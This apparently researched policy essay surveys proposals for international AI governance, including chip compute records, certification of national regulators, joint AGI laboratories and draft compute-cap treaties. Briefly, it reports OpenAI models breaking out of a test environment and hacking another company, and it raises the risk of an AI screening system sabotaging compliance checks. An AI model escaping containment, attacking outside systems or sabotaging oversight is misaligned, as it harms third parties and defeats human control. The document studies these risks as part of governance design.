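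The agency would also struggle to hire. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Private auditors could pay more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving them deep access to companies' confidential information, partly so that oversight doesn't depend entirely on governments' expertise. But an auditor that relied on the companies for its income would have its own reasons to be lenient.

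Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is more specific about penalties. Chips would keep signed records of how much computing a developer had used, and developers would have to prove facts such as a model's size and the completion of its safety tests. A developer would face closer scrutiny if its activity did not match what it had declared, a credible outsider reported a violation, a report did not arrive, or a training run exceeded an agreed threshold. After a first violation, the developer would have to make corrections and accept closer monitoring. If the problem continued, it would lose its certification. Serious or repeated violations would go to an international enforcement body, and states could respond with export controls.

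This would settle much of what happens after inspectors find tampered chips in the imagined data centre. Gomes also wants any remote restriction on chips to need approval from several parties, so that no single government could use the system against its rivals. But the records would depend on features that most existing chips lack, and Gomes acknowledges that checking total training compute this way is still a research problem. The enforcement body would also rely on states to act, as the IAEA does.

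Other researchers propose inspecting more than computing power. Under *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), organisations that might carry out banned research would declare themselves and accept auditors. AI systems would screen the organisations' code and report only possible violations, which would protect commercial secrets. This could catch the algorithmic advances that a compute threshold misses. But it would be far more intrusive, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had tricked the screening system and that the system wasn't sabotaging the checks.

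Some of this work could start before an agency exists. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. Krawec considers a public database of news, research papers and shipping information highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reports from developers as moderately feasible. A confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre is much closer to how the IAEA tracks nuclear material, but Krawec rates its feasibility as low because it needs a central body with the power to demand it.

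*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that export-control checks on where chips end up, including visits to data centres, could serve as a trial for later AI agreements. The visits would give inspectors practice and reveal technical problems early. They would do less to build trust with China, which would first encounter these methods as a means of enforcing American restrictions.

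## Certifying countries instead of companies

Belfield's agency would eventually inspect data centres. An agency could instead check how well governments supervise their own companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls this jurisdictional certification. Its proposed International AI Organization, the 2023 IAIO, would examine each state's AI rules and certify the states that met an international standard. Members would restrict trade with uncertified states. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which such rules would affect.

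### Why the agency would deal with states

Certifying countries instead of companies is partly meant to stop secrets from spreading. An inspector who judges whether a frontier model is safe may have to learn how its developer trained it, and could pass that knowledge to a rival. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that some states used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Under their scheme, only a company's home regulator would normally inspect it.

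A home regulator can also act quickly by suspending a licence under its own law, whereas the IAEA has to refer a serious violation to the Security Council, where it becomes a political dispute. States that disagree about issues such as privacy could still adopt the same minimum rules on public safety and apply them in their own ways.

The drawback is that every other state has to trust the home regulator. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of a lift company, and said that an inspection by the lift's owner might be less credible. Trager and colleagues quote Blix to support an optional service in which the IAIO would monitor companies for states that asked. But they expect the states with the most advanced companies to do their own monitoring, so other states would still have to trust the home regulator for the companies that matter most.

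### From a minimum standard to trade measures

The scheme has five steps:

1. *A minimum standard.* The IAIO develops it with national regulators and companies, starting with threats to public safety.
2. *National law and enforcement.* Each state writes the standard into its own law and gives a regulator the means to enforce it.
3. *An audit of the state.* The IAIO checks whether the state has adopted the rules and can reliably enforce them. It would probably also check for defined results, as the FATF does.
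4. *Certification.* A state receives a certificate if it complies fully, and keeps it for as long as it does.
5. *Trade measures.* Members limit AI-related trade with states that have no certificate.

For the second step, Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence. The first would cover each model above a compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware, and the developer or a third party would assess the risks. The second would cover the developer itself and depend on its security and its record of following the rules. The third would cover any data centre above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 advanced chips. Its operator would have to account for every such chip it bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers, and report customers who were training frontier models.

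The two example figures are roughly consistent, since a thousand chips, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. But the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold is a hundredth of the one Belfield chose a year later. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust their threshold as algorithms improved.

The proposal is much less specific about the audit, leaving open how often it would take place, who would withdraw a certificate, and whether a state could appeal. "Full compliance" is also a very demanding condition. The average state falls well short of full marks in ICAO's audits, so an IAIO that applied the condition strictly might certify hardly any states. A looser standard would require a pass mark, and states would argue over where to set it.

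### Limits on imports and limits on exports

The import measure would keep out goods that depend on uncertified AI. Under the broadest version, members would require that any AI involved in developing a product had been trained in a certified state. This would cover chatbot subscriptions and cars with built-in driving software, as well as an aircraft wing that contained no AI if engineers had used an uncertified model to design it.

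The export measure would keep specialised chips and other inputs from uncertified states, and could extend to finished models and AI products. Trager and colleagues would borrow a "no undercut" rule from the groups of states that control exports of missile and chemical technology, so that a buyer refused by one member couldn't go to another.

The import measure needs large markets to join because it works by taking away customers, while the export measure takes away the means of building AI and so needs the countries that make chips. A state with good chips of its own but few buyers at home would fear the import measure more.

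*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes two strengths of enforcement. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. In the strong version, a state must put the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments usually hesitate to punish a violator because each hopes that another will bear the cost. Under the strong version, punishment is automatic, and governments that want to avoid it have to agree to change the rules. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) partly matches the strong version, since the import ban is one of the standards a state would have to meet, but the export ban is only a possible addition.

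The strong version is harder to start and could fail suddenly. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, others might follow until only the basic version remained, or nothing.

### An example with three states

In an imaginary example with three states, Arcadia has a certificate and applies both trade measures. Belmora has copied Arcadia's laws, but its regulator has a tiny staff and has never refused a licence. Corvina has stayed outside the scheme.

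Arcadia's companies can sell AI products to every member and buy advanced chips, and they show their secrets only to Arcadia's regulator. In return, they need licences, which may delay their models. Arcadia's manufacturers can't use cheaper Corvinan AI in anything they export to other members, and its chip makers lose their Corvinan customers.

Belmora saves money on enforcement but then fails its audit, because the auditors check what the regulator does as well as what the law requires. Every AI company in Belmora loses access to Arcadia's market and chips, including any that followed the rules carefully. This is the harshest feature of certifying states, but it also gives careful companies a reason to press for a better regulator.

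Belmora could regain its certification by asking the IAIO to monitor its companies, while keeping the job of punishing them. Other members could also help, as they do in aviation. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

Corvina, a hypothetical non-member country, doesn't require licences, so it may attract developers who want to avoid them. It can sell to its own people and to other non-members, but it loses access to members' markets and, if it can't make advanced chips itself, its supply of them.

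Goods could slip through in several places:

- Between audits, Belmora still has its certificate. A Corvinan company could open an office there, train a model under the lax regulator, and sell it to Arcadia legally.
- A Belmoran reseller could buy chips from Arcadia and send them on to Corvina.
- A Corvinan developer could publish a model for anyone to download. An Arcadian engineer could then use it without any goods crossing a border.
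- A developer could split a training run between several data centres, each too small to need a licence. Trager and colleagues anticipate this, and suggest that regulators consider how close together the chips are and how fast the connections between them are.

### Why the scheme covers only civilian AI

Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as all AI except what is built "under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as military or intelligence work. They give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, private companies were producing most of the leading models, and in 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Second, governments were already discussing civilian rules. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, so civilian regulation should not wait for it.

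These are good reasons for the order of work, but the military exception is large. An army could train a system that no company could get a licence for, and the country would keep its certificate. A government could also remove a private project from the scheme by taking it over. Certification might help a military programme, because a certified state could import chips for civilian use and then give them to its army. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could track the location and ownership of AI chips, which would make such transfers easier to notice, but they leave the tracking optional.

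The boundary is also unclear for a model that a company builds and an army later buys. The model is civilian if classified by who built it. But Trager and colleagues also write that the distinction depends on how people apply the technology, which would make at least the army's use of the model military.

National laws often have a similar gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that exceptions for defence and national security recur across its sample, and that governments often regulate these fields through unpublished documents. An outside auditor might therefore be unable to tell whether any rules exist.

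Trager and colleagues expect civilian regulation to help with military AI later. Armies buy much of their technology from civilian suppliers, and regulators could test monitoring methods on companies first. Civilian regulation may well improve the reliability of military systems, but it would not reveal to one government what another was building in secret.

### Would exclusion hurt a state with its own chips and models?

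Some evidence supports the incentive argument. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects. They also note that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, though they concede that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. In aviation, accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, though better aircraft must explain much of that improvement.

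States seem to change their rules to keep access to markets and banks, but few could build a substitute for the world's airports or banking system. China, by contrast, has its own frontier developers and a very large home market, and it is working on its own chips.

The export measure would be a weak threat to China because the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to it. Offering to restore that supply in return for certification could work better. However, Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. China could pass every audit and still be refused, so the prospect of buying chips would give it little reason to accept audits.

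The import measure could hurt China much more. China exports manufactured goods to most of the world, and the broadest version would ban any that uncertified AI had helped to design. But members would lose those goods, and China could retaliate, so the threat is not very believable. A ban on Chinese AI services alone would be more believable but would hurt China less.

The United States is in an even stronger position because it is essential to the chip supply, so members could hardly use the export measure against it. The same is true under Belfield's chip agreement.

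Exclusion would work best on a medium-sized country that buys its chips abroad and sells AI products to members. Most frontier training takes place in other countries, but it is still worth keeping these countries in the scheme, since any of them could become a haven for developers who want to avoid the rules.

Trager and colleagues also give the leading states reasons to join that do not depend on exclusion. Companies under strict rules want their foreign competitors to face the same ones, which may be partly why American industry supported the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A serious AI accident anywhere could also turn the public against the whole industry, as accidents did with nuclear power. These are natural reasons for rivals to agree on standards, but they could do so without letting anyone audit them.

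In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that any incentive will be enough. He thinks national interests, domestic politics and bad timing make meaningful agreement in advance nearly impossible, and that researchers should work on how countries respond once transformative AI arrives. If he is right, the IAIO's best chance is to have a design ready for governments that suddenly want one.

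### Trade law

A member that banned Corvinan AI might face a complaint at the World Trade Organization. Trager and colleagues answer that trade agreements let governments restrict trade to protect essential security interests, and to protect life and health as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. The agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

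The measures might still have to pass a "necessity test". A WTO panel would consider how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the measures would probably pass if they were effective.

The last part of the test looks like the hardest. A careful company in Belmora could argue that Arcadia should test the company's model instead of banning it because of Belmora's regulator. Arcadia could reply that testing one finished model doesn't show whether the company protects the model from theft or what else the company is training. That reply is reasonable for frontier models but weak for a wing designed with an ordinary AI tool.

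### Tracing AI through supply chains

To enforce the import measure, customs officers would need to know which AI had contributed to a product. One model is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber. A plank from a well-managed forest looks like any other, so the FSC requires a certificate from each company that handles the wood on its way to market. Trager and colleagues, who draw the comparison, note that people can similarly mark digital files to show where they came from, but accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

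Timber passes physically from one company to the next, and each handover can leave a record, but a finished wing may show no trace that its designer consulted an uncertified model. For goods that AI helped to design, the import measure would therefore depend largely on manufacturers telling the truth. It looks practical for AI services that a known company sells directly, because a government can forbid its own firms to buy them.

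### Biased audits

Because a failed audit can close markets to a country, members might manipulate the result, failing a rival for political reasons or passing a powerful ally whose regulator is weak. Trager and colleagues consider this problem harder for AI than for aviation or nuclear energy, where they think the great powers' interests are more closely aligned.

The proposed board would include technical experts, civil society representatives, and states with and without frontier AI. The states with the most advanced AI industries might have reserved seats, as the leading nuclear states do at the IAEA. Staff could serve limited terms, with quotas for each region. These measures might persuade the leading states to join, but the reserved seats would also give those states influence over their own auditors.

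Trager and colleagues would also consider making the IAIO an independent non-profit instead of a UN agency. This idea gets some support from a finding by von Ingersleben, cited by the Institute for Law & AI, that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. But governments are likely to take more interest in what the experts decide once a certificate affects trade.

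Secrecy makes it even harder to set fair standards. Suppose a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power. Regulators everywhere should then lower their compute thresholds, but the company's government may not want to reveal why. Trager and colleagues suggest that the government could recommend the new threshold without explaining it, or privately brief a few trusted IAIO staff. A rival government might suspect that the new threshold was meant to slow down its own companies, and would have no way to check.

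A member that distrusted the IAIO could run its own audits. The US Federal Aviation Administration already does this in aviation, and can ban a country's airlines if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards. Such audits would protect the member if the IAIO certified a country too leniently, but if many members ran their own, the certificate would lose much of its value.

### Later versions and a rival approach

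Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process, and they wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months. They cited as a precedent the 1944 talks that led to ICAO, in which 52 governments agreed on a convention in about a month. Britain held an AI summit in November 2023, but governments have not founded the IAIO.

Harack and Trager, both co-authors, later developed parts of the idea. Harack pointed out in March 2024 that the scheme would not need a treaty, since each state could adopt the trade measures under its own law. At the Seoul summit that May, Trager called for an international reporting regime for AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power, arguing that it would help detect attempts to avoid national rules, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes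 highlighted at key summits* (2024). Such a regime could reveal that a company was taking advantage of Belmora's weak regulator before the next audit did.

Trager, Reuel and Heim also contributed to *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a narrower study of which AI issues need international rules. It compared nine policy areas on four factors: harm that crosses borders, companies' ability to move to countries with laxer rules, differences in governments' capacity to regulate, and the need for compatible rules. It found strong benefits in international rules for companies that provide computing power, which the IAIO's data centre licences would cover.

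Others have proposed similar designs. Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* recommends the FATF as a model for the G7's work on AI. The think tank CFG, in its *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Paris, February 2025), asked governments to commit to national AI regulators that would implement international safety standards. The forum that Altman described in July 2026 would certify countries as well as companies.

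Researchers can already compare countries' AI governance without an international agency. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades governance arrangements in five tiers, from S down to D. Tier B requires a dedicated body and some supporting arrangements. Tier S also requires funding and evidence that inspection recommendations have led to action. A survey like this can show that a country has no regulator, but it could easily fail to show that an existing regulator approves everything.

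The main alternative is to certify companies and their products. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends two certificates based on one standard, one for how a company manages AI and one for the product. Existing accreditation networks would help countries recognise each other's certificates. Certifying companies would be fairer to a careful company in Belmora, which could earn its own certificates, but it would provide no information about companies that never applied.

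*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) acknowledges that buyers may not care about company certificates, so these also need something to give them force. The article cites a new Connecticut law that sets up a pilot programme for independent organisations to assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety objectives. A national regulator could use such organisations to test models, and the IAIO could then audit the regulator.

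## A single multinational project to build AGI

Some proposals would have several countries build frontier AI together, whereas inspection and certification leave that work to the companies and governments already doing it. Most of these proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the strictest would forbid anyone else to build frontier AI.

### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

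In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed one highly secure laboratory that states would set up by treaty and support jointly. Only this laboratory could train AI using more than a set amount of computing power. They proposed more than an inspectorate because they feared that a model might become dangerous during training, before anyone could test the finished product. Someone would have to monitor the training and be able to stop it, which they thought required all such training to take place in one tightly controlled facility.

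The United States and China might lead the project with an initial group of supporters, but they would have to promise early on that every other country could join. Members would accept the ban and receive a share of the benefits, though not necessarily access to the research. The laboratory would vet scientists for security and choose them for their expertise, with as much international balance as possible. Hausenloy and colleagues did not say how members would vote or divide the costs.

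The laboratory would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore, and would have no internet connection. Scientists would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they revealed secrets. They could not take a similar AI job after leaving.

Under Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal, the project's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and look for designs that people could understand and keep within known limits. Once they had a model that matched existing ones and was provably safe, they would slowly make it more capable. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admitted there was little evidence yet for the safer designs, so the wait could be long.

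The first benefits would be scientific. The laboratory would build narrow systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and use them, for example, to look for new medicines. Discoveries cost almost nothing to copy, so every member could have them. General-purpose systems might later earn large profits, which members would share equitably, though Hausenloy and colleagues gave no formula for dividing them.

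To enforce the ban, MAGIC's members would require cloud companies to refuse any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would check that other members did the same. The 2023 IAIO proposal gave the same figure as an example, but there it was the point at which a developer would need a licence. Later, MAGIC's members would keep a directory of advanced chips. They would refuse to export chips, chip designs or manufacturing equipment to any country that stayed out or broke the rules.

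Hausenloy and colleagues argued that the first step needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. That works for rented computing, but no cloud provider can refuse service to a company or army that uses its own data centre.

The limit would also become harder to enforce. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed lowering it as algorithms improved, so that it continued to cover equally capable models. If training costs fell tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cited, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 would have to fall to 10²² by 2027. A single chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can perform that much computation in under four months, so monitoring large data centres would not be enough to enforce the limit.

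### Why the exclusive right matters

Without a ban, MAGIC would be one more competitor, and probably a slow one. If its scientists trained a model, could not prove it safe, and stopped, companies using ordinary methods would carry on and overtake them. Hausenloy and colleagues accepted that safer designs would perform somewhat worse and that unsafe systems would win in a competitive market. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, similarly relies on a worldwide cap on computing power to let the laboratory do its research without joining a race.

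A partial monopoly might still help. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that frontier development may be easier to keep safe and secure if a large part of it takes place in one international institution. The US-led partnership that Belfield proposed could gradually reach such a share by getting new chips first. Until then, it would have to keep up with other developers, and stopping would risk falling behind them.

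If MAGIC does have the exclusive right, it needs the powers of an enforcement treaty before its laboratory has produced anything. Members must agree on a limit, find hidden training runs and punish violators. The United States would have to halt its leading companies at once, in exchange for a share of discoveries that might be years away.

A ban that worked would remove much of the danger even without a laboratory. The laboratory may mainly help make the ban bearable, by giving members some of the benefits they gave up and doing research that might one day let them relax it. Hausenloy and colleagues cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a precedent. Its members phased out harmful chemicals while industry moved to substitutes, whereas MAGIC's members would impose the ban before looking for a substitute.

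Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility. They imagined the United States and a few other countries banning large training runs under their own laws and building a treaty on those bans. This would allow a quicker start, but American companies might have to stop before China had promised anything.

### GUARD

Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's designers, also founded ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would first stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years and then set up international institutions to keep the restrictions in place. One of these institutions would be a joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD).

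In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti says that GUARD could do more advanced research than private companies would be allowed to do. It would therefore have a monopoly on AI more capable than anything companies may build but short of superintelligence. Its purpose is safety, and countries that sign would get access to the results as a reward. Miotti does not explain how those countries would vote.

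A separate commission, similar to the IAEA, would monitor computing power and check that countries enforced the rules. This is better than having one body run the laboratory and inspect it, because that body would have an interest in overlooking the laboratory's faults.

The podcast's host asked whether a country such as Nigeria would receive GUARD's discoveries, since many could also do harm. Miotti replied that the laboratory would release only work it had shown to be safe, and might give some of it only to member governments. A more powerful AlphaFold, for example, could help someone design new pathogens, Miotti said. MAGIC's first promised benefits were of this kind, so members might have to wait longer for them than the 2023 proposal implied.

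A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A Narrow Path* suggested that if GUARD sold shares and access to its models, the AI industry might accept it more readily. Researchers at Forethought have worked out a similar project.

### The Intelsat model

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, takes as its model Intelsat, the organisation that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964, two years after a US law committed the country to a global system. Members invested and received a return, and private companies built the satellites under contract. By 1969, the network covered the world.

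Votes depended on how much each member was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 per cent from the other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If members were still divided after 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

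Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade without needing inspections. European countries considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, and the Soviet system, which began in 1971, stayed small. An AGI project would face a much stronger competitor in China. AGI would also have more military value than communications satellites did, which would make the United States less willing to share it.

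MacAskill and Hadshar left open whether an international AGI project was a good idea. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by MacAskill, tentatively concludes that it is and includes a draft treaty, with a warning that many of the details are probably wrong. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence.

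The project would have a near-monopoly. Members would need its approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Other countries that kept to the project's limit would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members. China could join, but not as a founder.

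MacAskill's main aims are to give the developers time to slow down at dangerous moments and to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence. The voting rules serve the second aim less well than they appear to, because the United States could make most decisions alone. It would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could not vote.

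Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The founders' consent is the more important safeguard because, if only founders held voting shares at the start, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes (78 per cent) and could reach two thirds alone. But the draft treaty at the end of the Forethought note omits the consent requirement. Under that wording, the allies might have no say even in major decisions until other countries had bought shares.

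The treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreements. Members would replace it within five years of achieving AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. When Intelsat's members renegotiated, they capped the American vote at 40 per cent. A country that had gained a decisive advantage from AGI might be much less willing to give up votes.

### A partnership of mid-sized economies

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project without the United States or China. Its 29 authors, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, write for countries that have substantial talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. They estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Countries that rely on foreign models risk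 losing access to them or having their data copied, while countries that avoid foreign models may fall behind economically and militarily.

The partnership would not have a monopoly or try to ban anyone else's work. Its main aim is national independence, which it would support by guaranteeing access to its own models. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founders to decide who votes and whether to license the models or release them openly. They suggest members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive rights in proportion.

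*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, renewed the case for a multinational project in 2026. In June, European organisations gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which could help them find flaws in their own software, and lost it ten days later on the orders of the US government. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. The paper argues that access to a model gives a country no say in how the developer trains and controls it. Members of a partnership would have that say, though the paper concedes that this would not make the partnership favour safety by default.

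Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in EU commitments to computing infrastructure, but they project that a single leading cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028. They accept that members of the partnership would probably have to invest much more, and hope that better algorithms will reduce the need to match American spending. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Some of these researchers have already moved to the United States, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave.

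The partnership would also not be fully independent, because it would need American chips. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats the June order as a direct exercise of the US government's control over AI laboratories, and Washington could restrict chips as well as models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has about a tenth of America's operational AI computing capacity. Distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model, would let members combine their capacity, but nobody has shown that the newest techniques work at the scale of the largest models. If they do work at that scale, they will also make a ban like MAGIC's easier to evade.

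### Concentrated power

Whoever controls the only laboratory allowed to build the most capable AI could gain power over everyone else. When the podcast's host raised the risk of authoritarian control, Miotti replied that people already accept that nobody may build a nuclear weapon at home, and that letting dangerous AI spread would eventually require much more surveillance. His reply is a fair defence of the ban, but it does not cover what the laboratory's own directors might do.

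To stop the United States from seizing the project, MacAskill proposes dividing control among the founding countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. These measures matter because enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, which the United States could block with its 52 per cent share. But half the data centres would be on American soil, where the government could try to disable the switches first.

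Even weak checks might be better than none if the alternative is an American project that allies cannot influence. An international project compares less favourably with private development. Forethought lists concentration and abuse of power among such a project's disadvantages relative to regulated companies.

### Theft of the model

Anyone who stole a copy of the model could use it outside the project's controls. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model without government help. A joint project would have that help, but it would also have staff and officials from several countries, any of whom might leak. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology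 from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable.

MAGIC's designers would let most countries join without seeing the research. They cited the Manhattan Project, which they said the United States kept secret even though 130,000 people worked on it. It is a poor example, because Soviet spies inside the project passed its secrets to Moscow. MacAskill's divided encryption would protect a stored model better than one in use, because the project would normally have to decrypt the model to run it.

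A thief might need only the project's methods, not the model itself. Hausenloy and colleagues warned that methods for getting the same performance from smaller models could, if released, make the largest models much more capable. Such methods would also help outsiders build stronger models while staying below the ban's limit.

### A faster race

MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in its note in exchange for a lead large enough to let the developers pause. The project would not have that lead if China stayed outside and kept pace, or stole the model. In the same note, Forethought acknowledges that a project led by democracies is less likely than a UN one to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

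MAGIC would avoid a race if both the United States and China joined and kept to the ban. The partnership of mid-sized economies would add another developer to the race. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership would not need to make short-term profits and could attract researchers by being responsible, which might push companies to compete on safety. That is possible, but members who joined because they feared falling behind would have little patience with a long pause.

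### Deadlock among members

Deadlock matters more when the project has rivals. If MAGIC's members could not agree to train a larger model, nobody would overtake them as long as the ban held. A partnership without a monopoly would fall behind while its members argued, so Abecassis and colleagues want appointed managers to run it day to day, with governments supervising them.

Intelsat's 60-day rule is a more precise remedy, since it let a minority delay a decision without stopping it. But a member worried about the deployment of a dangerous model may want a permanent veto. MacAskill's rules would let any four founders withhold consent to deployment, while leaving routine decisions to the American majority. Deciding what counts as routine is difficult, however. The draft treaty does not list the size of the next training run as a major decision, so the United States could settle it alone.

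## Draft treaties to cap or halt development

A laboratory such as MAGIC, with the sole right to build frontier AI, would need a treaty to stop everyone else from building it. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers and campaigners drafted or outlined five treaties that would cap, pause or halt development. No government has negotiated any of them.

### A cap first and an agency later

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a worldwide limit on training compute in fourteen draft articles. Each member would "prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would stay legal, but anyone developing or using them would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.

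Because Miotti's text covers "possession and use", members would have to make their citizens delete models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 such models and had released many of them for anyone to download, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later draft treaty. Miotti's text also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computing they need, but it contains no test for recognising either.

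Even counting operations could cause disputes. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most training in shorter, faster formats, so a company could argue that its 16-bit operations did not count in full. The later draft avoids this by converting operations to a 16-bit standard or counting them all in the format used, whichever gives the higher total.

Members would promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would verify compliance, study how to control powerful AI, and adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. A promise to negotiate is weak, however. Nuclear powers made a similar promise about disarmament in the NPT, and they still have nuclear weapons.

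Until the agency existed, members would report their own large concentrations of advanced chips and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The treaty itself gives nobody a right to inspect, but members would negotiate a protocol for admitting independent evaluators. Each member must also regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a training run at the limit, and a failed test would show that its government could not enforce its own ban.

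The treaty has no penalty for violations. Members would report suspected projects to the UN Security Council and settle disputes among themselves peacefully. Any member could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, so two countries with no frontier developers could bring it into force.

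### An exception for one laboratory

An open letter of October 2023 called for a treaty that combined a compute limit with a joint laboratory. Tolga Bilge's outline, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would bar everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). An international commission would monitor compliance, and the thresholds would fall as algorithms improved. The letter also asked for wide access to models whose abilities stayed within safe limits, to give countries less reason to race.

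ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would likewise let a joint laboratory, GUARD, go further than companies, and it adds a fixed period of 20 years without superintelligence. Companies would know how long they must wait, but researchers might learn to control superintelligence in five years, or still not know how after 20.

Letting one laboratory exceed the limit is hard to reconcile with the reason for the limit. If nobody knows how to build a safe system of a certain size, an international team doesn't know either. Scholefield and colleagues left such an exemption out of their own proposed treaty.

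### A pause that depends on findings

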